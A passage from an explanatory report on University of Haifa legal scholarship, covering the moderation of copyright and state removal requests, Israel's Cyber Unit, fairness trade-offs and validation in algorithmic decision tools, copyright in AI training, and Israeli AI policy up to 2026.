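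YouTube's Content ID enforces copyright, but YouTube also takes a share of the advertising revenue the system collects for owners. Only owners of a substantial body of frequently uploaded material qualify to use it, so the system mainly protects the works that are likely to earn the most.

Under the proposal, YouTube would keep Content ID for business purposes and install an independent tool to decide what infringes copyright. The tool could label videos itself, or use YouTube's labels but make its own predictions. It would learn from judges' decisions and from reviewers at bodies such as libraries and universities. If it found the film review lawful, YouTube could not remove the review as an infringement, even if Content ID flagged it. The main difference from contesting algorithms is that this tool would cover only removals based on the platform's legal duties, while the second system in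 that proposal could examine every removal.

Elkin-Koren and Perel admit that an independent tool might be less accurate, because it might lack information about who watches a video. That information can help to identify illegal material whose meaning users have disguised. They see its absence as partly an advantage, because it protects viewers' privacy. The tool would run on the platform's premises, so the data would not have to leave, but Elkin-Koren and Perel do not say who should own what the tool learns from it.

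The researchers don't expect platforms to adopt the design voluntarily. Facebook had reportedly turned down an outside moderation tool called Utopia, and YouTube could lose the money it makes when copyright owners claim revenue from fair uses. The law would therefore have to require the design.

### When the state asks informally

Separation of functions would work best where the law clearly requires a removal. But governments often get what they want without giving an order. HCLT's two founders, Birnhack and Elkin-Koren, made this point in *The Invisible Handshake* (2003), when both taught at Haifa. The paper described how states let private companies take control of much of the internet in the 1990s and then, especially after September 11, 2001, turned to those companies for help with policing.

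Their clearest example is an eBay executive who told a conference of law enforcement agents that the company would hand over information on request, without a subpoena. The police get data, and the company gets help against fraud and better relations with the authorities, but the user loses the protection of a judge. Constitutional limits on the state offer little help when a company willingly acts on the state's behalf.

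Israel's Cyber Unit became a test of this argument. The unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, looks for posts that may break Israeli criminal law and reports them to companies such as Facebook and Google, which decide whether to remove them. According to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), the unit made more than 14,000 removal requests in 2018, up from 2,200 in 2016, and the companies granted the overwhelming majority.

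ACRI and Adalah, a legal center for Israel's Arab minority, asked the Supreme Court to stop the practice. They argued that it severely violated freedom of expression and due process and that no law authorized it. Adalah's *Israeli Supreme Court green lights Israel's 'Cyber Unit'* (2021) adds that users often don't know that the state has reported them. The state replied that the unit was not exercising governmental power because it only made requests, which the platforms were free to refuse.

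The Israeli Supreme Court (2021) rejected the petition on April 12 but did not accept all of the state's arguments. Justice Hanan Melcer wrote the main opinion, and two colleagues agreed. Shadmy and Shany (2021) explain that the court considered the requests government acts but held that they need no specific statute, because the government has residual power to act where no law gives the task to someone else. They call the decision "significant yet deeply flawed". Melcer also advised the Knesset to legislate, The Jerusalem Post reported.

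The high rate of compliance does not show whether the platforms were really free to refuse. They might have agreed because the posts plainly broke the platforms' rules, or because they wanted to stay on good terms with a government that can regulate them. A fair test would compare the unit's requests with ordinary users' complaints about similar posts.

The records for such a comparison are hard to get. Ken-Dror Feldman and Elkin-Koren (2020), in *Transparency in the Digital Environment*, note that Israel's freedom of information law gives citizens a right to information from public authorities. But the state now does much of its work through servers and data that private companies own.

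The case also shows a gap in the separation of functions. A voluntary request creates no legal duty, so a platform could remove the post under its own community rules without consulting the independent tool. A contesting algorithm would catch the removal if it also covered those rules. But it would be a poor check on the Cyber Unit if the government controlled it. Telling users that the state had asked for a removal would be easier than building either system, and few users could challenge the request without that information.

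### How much of this exists in 2026

No major platform is publicly known to run an independent contesting system or a separate public enforcement tool, and no known law requires either. Waiting for companies to act has worked poorly in the United States. Monteiro (2026) argues that when Congress protected platforms from liability in the 1990s, it expected users to make their own choices about content, but that the tools for this never appeared.

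European law has pursued the same aims by other means. The 2019 copyright directive, which pushed large platforms toward filtering, also forbids them to block lawful quotation, criticism and parody. It gives users a complaint procedure with human review. Users can also turn to dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act, but those bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms.

Germany came closest to fair use by design in 2021, when it turned the directive into rules that software can apply. An automatic filter must normally leave up a video that uses no more than 15 seconds of a film, as long as the clip is less than half of the film, the uploader combines it with other material, and the upload earns little or nothing. The critic's 40-second clip is too long to qualify, but the critic can mark it as a lawful quotation, and the review will then usually stay online until any complaint is decided.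 Unlike Elkin-Koren's system, the German one does not adapt to new rulings. It also encourages the behavior that Burk described, since a critic who wants to avoid trouble has a good reason to cut every clip to 15 seconds.

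## What do Haifa scholars propose for AI, and where does Israeli policy stand?

Courts, lenders and hospitals use software to predict what people will do or need, and official guidance requires this software to be fair. Jane Bambauer, who teaches law at the University of Florida, and Tal Zarsky, Haifa's law dean, argue in *Fair-Enough AI* (2025) that such guidance is too vague to follow.

### When fairness goals conflict

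Their opening example is a court system choosing a tool to predict which defendants would endanger the public if released before trial. Three products remain:

- Tool A is fairly accurate, but it overstates the risk more often for Black and male defendants.
- Tool B spreads its errors evenly across groups, but it makes slightly more of them.
- Tool C is as accurate as A and as even as B, but it needs more sensitive personal data.

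European and American frameworks call for accuracy, equal treatment and privacy, but don't specify which the court should give up. Bambauer and Zarsky describe this as abdication. They say it leads to ad hoc criticism, because a regulator can always find some way in which the finished system is unfair if nobody sets priorities in advance. They cite a medical review that criticized one group of heart-risk scores for assigning too many Black patients to lower-risk treatment, and in the next paragraph criticized another group for the opposite.

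They distinguish five forms of unfairness, and fixing one can make another worse:

| Form | What goes wrong | What a fix may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Predictions are often wrong | Privacy, if the tool needs more data |
| Bias | Errors or harsh treatment fall more on one group | Accuracy or privacy |
| Disproportionality | A trivial difference between two people changes the result a lot | Accuracy, or more bias |
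| Manipulability | People who know the system can game it | Transparency |
| Opaqueness | People can't understand the decision | Accuracy, or easier gaming |

There are also conflicts within a single row. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica looked at defendants who had not reoffended. Detaining everyone with a medium or high score would have meant detaining the Black defendants in this group at almost twice the rate of the white ones. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to be rearrested.

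An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose police later rearrest 60% of people with high scores and 20% of people with low scores, whatever their group. In one group of 1,000, half have high scores. Of the 600 people in that group who avoid rearrest, 200 (a third) had high scores. In a second group of 1,000, only 200 have high scores. Of the 720 who avoid rearrest, 80 (11%) had high scores. The score is equally reliable for both groups, but among people who avoid rearrest, those in the first group are three times as likely to have had a high score.

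Bambauer and Zarsky think courts can reduce the harm by using the scores differently. In a New York study, rearrest rates within two years ranged from 28% to 64% for scores between 5 and 10, so detaining everyone in that range would jail many people who would not have reoffended. A judge could instead set bail for scores of 5 and 6, order electronic monitoring for 7 and 8, and detain only people with a 9 or 10.

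### What counts as fair enough

Their proposed standard has two parts. First, developers should fix every flaw they can without making the system significantly worse in another respect. For example, one American health tool used patients' past medical costs to measure how sick they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had more often declined treatment for financial and other reasons. A better measure of health could probably have corrected this with little harm to other goals.

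Second, once developers have made such improvements, almost any conscientious and well-considered trade-off is fair enough, unless a statute, regulation or court ruling has settled the priority. Developers should write down what they chose and why.

None of the three pretrial tools is better than another in every respect, so by this standard the court could defend any of them. It could not defend a fourth tool that combined A's uneven errors with B's lower accuracy. The standard rules out careless designs, but whoever builds or buys the system still has to choose among the defensible ones, which is the hardest choice.

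The main weakness of Bambauer and Zarsky's approach is that a lender that profits from accuracy would choose how much bias to accept and write its own justification, while the applicants who bear the errors would have no say. They partly address this by proposing sandboxes, supervised trials in which regulators shield companies from legal risk in exchange for "radical transparency". Most of the article advises companies on how to manage without clearer standards, although the center's *AI and Law* page presents it as a call for them.

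Bambauer and Zarsky also want critics to compare software with the people it would replace. They read the research as showing that algorithms tend to reduce bias in practice, though some of the studies they cite are less encouraging. In one, a law requiring judges to consider risk scores reduced pretrial detention only until the judges returned to their old habits, and the study found no promising reduction in the racial gap.

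### Proof that a system works

In *Beyond Explainability* (2025), the Haifa scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel focus on opaqueness. They think regulators rely too much on explanations, which can be wrong and can make people trust bad advice. They want the law to require validation, meaning evidence that a system's output is reliable, consistent and robust. Their abstract describes a shift from explanation to validation, but in the article they ask for both, and developers would still have to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

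They sort systems into four types:

| | People can interpret it | People can't interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| **Validated** | Simple models, such as linear regression for managing inventory | Many deep learning systems, such as a well-tested diagnostic tool |
| **Not validated** | Provisional systems, suitable for a sandbox | The most dangerous type, such as a flawed credit score, which the law may have to ban |

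Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel propose that an independent body check a diagnostic tool that nobody can fully explain before a hospital could use it. The body would assess the tool's technical performance, fairness and compliance with the law. Public money would help pay for standard datasets and computing power so that small companies could afford the tests. Testing would continue after release. The developer would have to document its data, its methods and the tool's limits, and people would oversee sensitive uses. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also suggest strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm a failure causes even if they had been careful.

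The article does not set an acceptable error rate, specify how often to repeat the tests, or settle how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing. The fairness test also has the problem that Bambauer and Zarsky describe. COMPAS would pass a test of whether a score means the same thing for every group, but fail one that compared how often harmless people in each group get high scores. An independent tester can measure both, but lawmakers would have to decide which measure to use.

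Someone harmed by a decision could lose the means to challenge it. Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that tests show to be right 95% of the time, which means 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions. An applicant it wrongly refuses can't tell from the accuracy rate which fact about her it got wrong, so she has little to put in an appeal. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel acknowledge a similar problem with credit scores, where people can't find or challenge the source of a bias without an explanation.

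According to the law firm Gornitzky, an Israeli judge ruled on a government agency's system that had started as a pilot several years earlier and had never been updated. Nobody knew how it reached its results, and it was unclear whether anyone had ever validated it. The judge reasoned that if nobody could explain the system, nobody could validate or justify its conclusions either. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, by contrast, think testing can establish that an unexplained system is reliable.

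But an explanation might not help the refused applicant much either. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Wasserman-Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren asked whether software that explains AI decisions can support a legal right to explanation. They concluded that such software mainly strengthens the authority of the system that made the decision, and urged regulators to reconsider that right. Bambauer and Zarsky mention the more modest remedy of telling people what would have had to be different for them to qualify. If the office told the applicant that she would have qualified with a recorded income 200 shekels lower, she could at least check whether the record was right.

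### Mergers, disputes and authorship

Other Haifa researchers apply older fields of law to AI. Michal Gal and Daniel Rubinfeld's *Algorithms, AI, and Mergers* discusses companies that use algorithms to coordinate their behavior and suggests how competition law should adapt. This matters for mergers because coordination is usually easier among fewer companies, and algorithms may allow larger groups to coordinate too.

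In their 2025 article *AI and the Future of Disputing: Naming, Blaming, Claiming, and Preventing*, Orna Rabinovich-Einy, Ethan Katsh and Talia Schwartz-Maor examine how AI could help resolve disputes online and prevent some from escalating. The terms "naming," "blaming" and "claiming" come from a classic account of how people recognize an injury, hold someone responsible and demand a remedy.

In his book *The Rise of the AI Author* (2025), Eldar Haber examines how AI changes the idea of authorship and questions long-standing assumptions about creativity and ownership.

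### May developers train AI on copyrighted works?

Developers usually train AI systems by copying other people's work. Peled (2023), in *Can Copyrighted Content be Used for Machine Learning?*, notes that training needs so much material that it almost always includes copyrighted works. According to Legal 500's *Israel Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Israeli Ministry of Justice published an opinion on December 18, 2022, concluding that copyright law generally permits such training.

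Herzog's *Ministry of Justice Opinion on the Use of Copyrighted Works* (2023), a law firm's summary, sets out three grounds:

- **Fair use.** The ministry treated building a training database as "private study" and "research", two purposes that Israel's Copyright Act names. It also considered training transformative, because it gives the works a new meaning and context.
- **Incidental use.** The individual works are only a means of teaching a computer to do a task.
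- **Transient use.** A developer may make temporary copies for a lawful purpose if it deletes them afterward and they have no significant economic value of their own.

The ministry made exceptions. A company that trains an image generator on millions of photographs can rely on incidental use, but a company can't if it uses only a single photographer's pictures to produce similar photographs, or if it exploits the database itself commercially. The opinion doesn't cover what a trained system produces or bind the courts, although Herzog expects them to give it weight. *Israeli Ministry of Justice Opines on Fair Use of Copyrighted Content* (law.co.il, 2022) describes the main conclusion more cautiously, as "likely" fair use.

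The fair use argument seems weakest on market harm. The ministry published it less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, before there was much evidence of how AI-generated text and images would compete with the writers and artists whose work the systems were trained on. A court could now weigh market harm differently.

Jonathan Band, an American copyright lawyer, welcomed the opinion, saying it provided legal certainty and was consistent with other countries' approaches. He pointed to Japan's and Singapore's exceptions for text and data mining, and to a British plan to widen a similar exception. But Japan's and Singapore's exceptions are statutes, while Israeli developers have only a ministry's interpretation of a general standard.

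After Elkin-Koren moved to Tel Aviv, she, Hacohen and colleagues asked in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) when a model's output infringes copyright, and whether mathematics developed for privacy can answer that. They mostly left training aside, though they saw compelling arguments that it may be fair use.

One such method is differential privacy, which limits how much any single item in the training data can affect the result. If the item is a song, the rule is:

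P(infringing copy, with the song) ≤ e^α × P(infringing copy, without it) + β

Here α and β are small numbers the designer chooses. Suppose a model trained without the song has a one-in-a-million chance of copying it illegally. With α at 0.1 and β at zero, adding the song to the training data can raise that chance to at most about 1.1 in a million.

Elkin-Koren and her co-authors, who include two computer scientists, object that this is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because copyright law sometimes lets a new work draw heavily on an old one. Anyone may reuse works whose copyright has expired, as well as the ideas and facts in any work. The US Supreme Court also accepted the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", even though it copied much of the original.

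They illustrate the lenient side with Andy Warhol's series of portraits of the musician Prince, which he made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's photograph without being trained on the photograph itself. A test that checked only whether the photograph was in the training data would miss this.

A more flexible method, near access-freeness, compares a model's output with what a "safe" model for each work would produce. A designer could let the safe model for a song learn enough from it to write a parody. But the safe models for all the other works would not have been trained on the song, so they would almost never produce the parody. The real model has to stay close to every safe model, so it would rarely produce the parody either. Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather use such mathematics to help judges measure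 how original a work is than to decide whether someone infringed.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), which develops its own mathematical guarantees, accepts these legal points but calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man. It argues that designers have to choose which way to err because no formula captures all of copyright. That reply is fair if a company applies a strict filter to its own model, but weaker if regulators or courts adopt the filter as a standard, because models would then withhold lawful parodies much as copyright filters block lawful videos.

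Israel has not replaced the 2022 opinion. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for comments only on copyright barriers facing libraries, archives and museums. The Library Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents two American library associations, asked Israel to stop contracts from overriding uses that the Copyright Act permits. The ministry thinks such terms are unenforceable in standard contracts, but a court would enforce them in negotiated ones. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a publisher could still forbid training in a negotiated license, even where the training is fair use. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports no Israeli copyright decisions or pending cases on AI.

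### Israel's AI policy since 2023

Israel's minister of innovation, science and technology endorsed a national AI policy on December 13, 2023. *Proactive caution*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes the policy as a choice to rely on existing law, nonbinding guidance and international principles instead of an AI statute. Each regulator is supposed to deal with AI in its own field, so the banking supervisor would handle automated lending and the health ministry diagnostic tools.

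The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* lists the policy's instructions to regulators, who should respond to a concrete need, follow leading international rules where possible, match the rules to the risk, move gradually, prefer soft measures in suitable cases, and consult experts and the people affected. The policy also adopts six ethical principles adapted from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. These include equality, transparency and reliability, but according to the institute, the policy does not rank them. An Israeli court choosing among the three pretrial tools would therefore get no more guidance from the principles than an American court has.

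The institute saw advantages in flexibility but doubted that the government would pay for it. Two earlier expert reports had recommended spending about 5 billion and 10 billion shekels on AI, but a February 2023 government decision authorized up to 500 million for 2023 to 2026. A knowledge center planned to advise the regulators had neither its full funding nor its staff when the institute wrote. The recommendations apply only to the private sector, so they would not have covered the agency system that the Israeli judge criticized. A separate committee was working on government use.

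Later plans have put more weight on technology and growth. The Israel Innovation Authority's *AI National Program* (2025) keeps the goal of regulation that encourages "responsible innovation" and fits international standards, and calls for sandboxes. In October 2025 the government announced a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, intended to make Israel a "global AI superpower". J-Wire's *Israel launches new AI strategy* (2026) reports that the cabinet unanimously approved the directorate's preliminary work plan in May 2026.

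In mid-2026 the government approved a broader set of policies affecting work and education, according to JBizNews' *Israel attempts an AI catch-up revolution*. The business newspaper Globes criticized the directorate's national plan in *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, which counts it as the fourth proposal since 2019 and says it ignores the need for a supercomputer, an independent Israeli language model and more electricity.

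In June 2026, the Knesset's constitution committee began debating whether to require labels on deepfakes in election advertising (Gabbai 2026, *The Revolution That Will Change the Elections*, in Hebrew). The acting head of the elections committee warned that anyone with a phone could make a picture of him voting for a particular party. Such a law would fit the existing approach because it would cover one use of AI in one field.

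Elections then brought in a new Knesset. On November 18, it approved its first bills in a preliminary vote, and they concerned the courts and the media, according to IsraelInfo's Russian-language report *26th Knesset Approves First Bills* (2026). AI could still move up the agenda. Before the election, former prime minister Naftali Bennett formed an AI advisory committee to strengthen Israel's technological edge, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Naftali Bennett forms AI committee to shape Israel's tech policy*.

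### Have Haifa scholars influenced the policy?

Haifa scholars do meet the officials responsible for AI policy. On December 17, 2025, the University of Haifa's law faculty held a conference titled *Financial Regulation and Technology in an Era of Uncertainty*. Geslevich Packin, one of its organizers, moderated a panel with the innovation ministry's director of AI policy and regulation, a Justice Ministry lawyer for emerging technologies and an official from the Israel Securities Authority. Haber chaired a session on privacy and AI in finance, where Ken-Dror Feldman spoke. The program shows that scholars and officials had a chance to exchange ideas, but it doesn't show whether any official changed a decision afterward.

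The faculty's clinic also works with public institutions and is another possible route, though here too, advice doesn't necessarily change what an institution does.

The documented academic influence on the 2023 policy came from outside Haifa. The Israel Tech Policy Institute traces an earlier government paper behind the policy partly to a subcommittee on ethics and regulation, headed by Karine Nahon, in a national initiative led by Tel Aviv University. Neither the institute's account of the policy nor Herzog's account of the copyright opinion credits a Haifa scholar. Both Haifa articles recommend sandboxes, but the government had already done so in 2023, two years before the articles appeared, so the resemblance doesn't prove influence.

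The Justice Ministry's main argument about training data rests on the fair use section of the 2007 Copyright Act. Both of the center's founders took part in the Knesset's debates on that law, but that alone does not show that they changed the wording AI developers now rely on.
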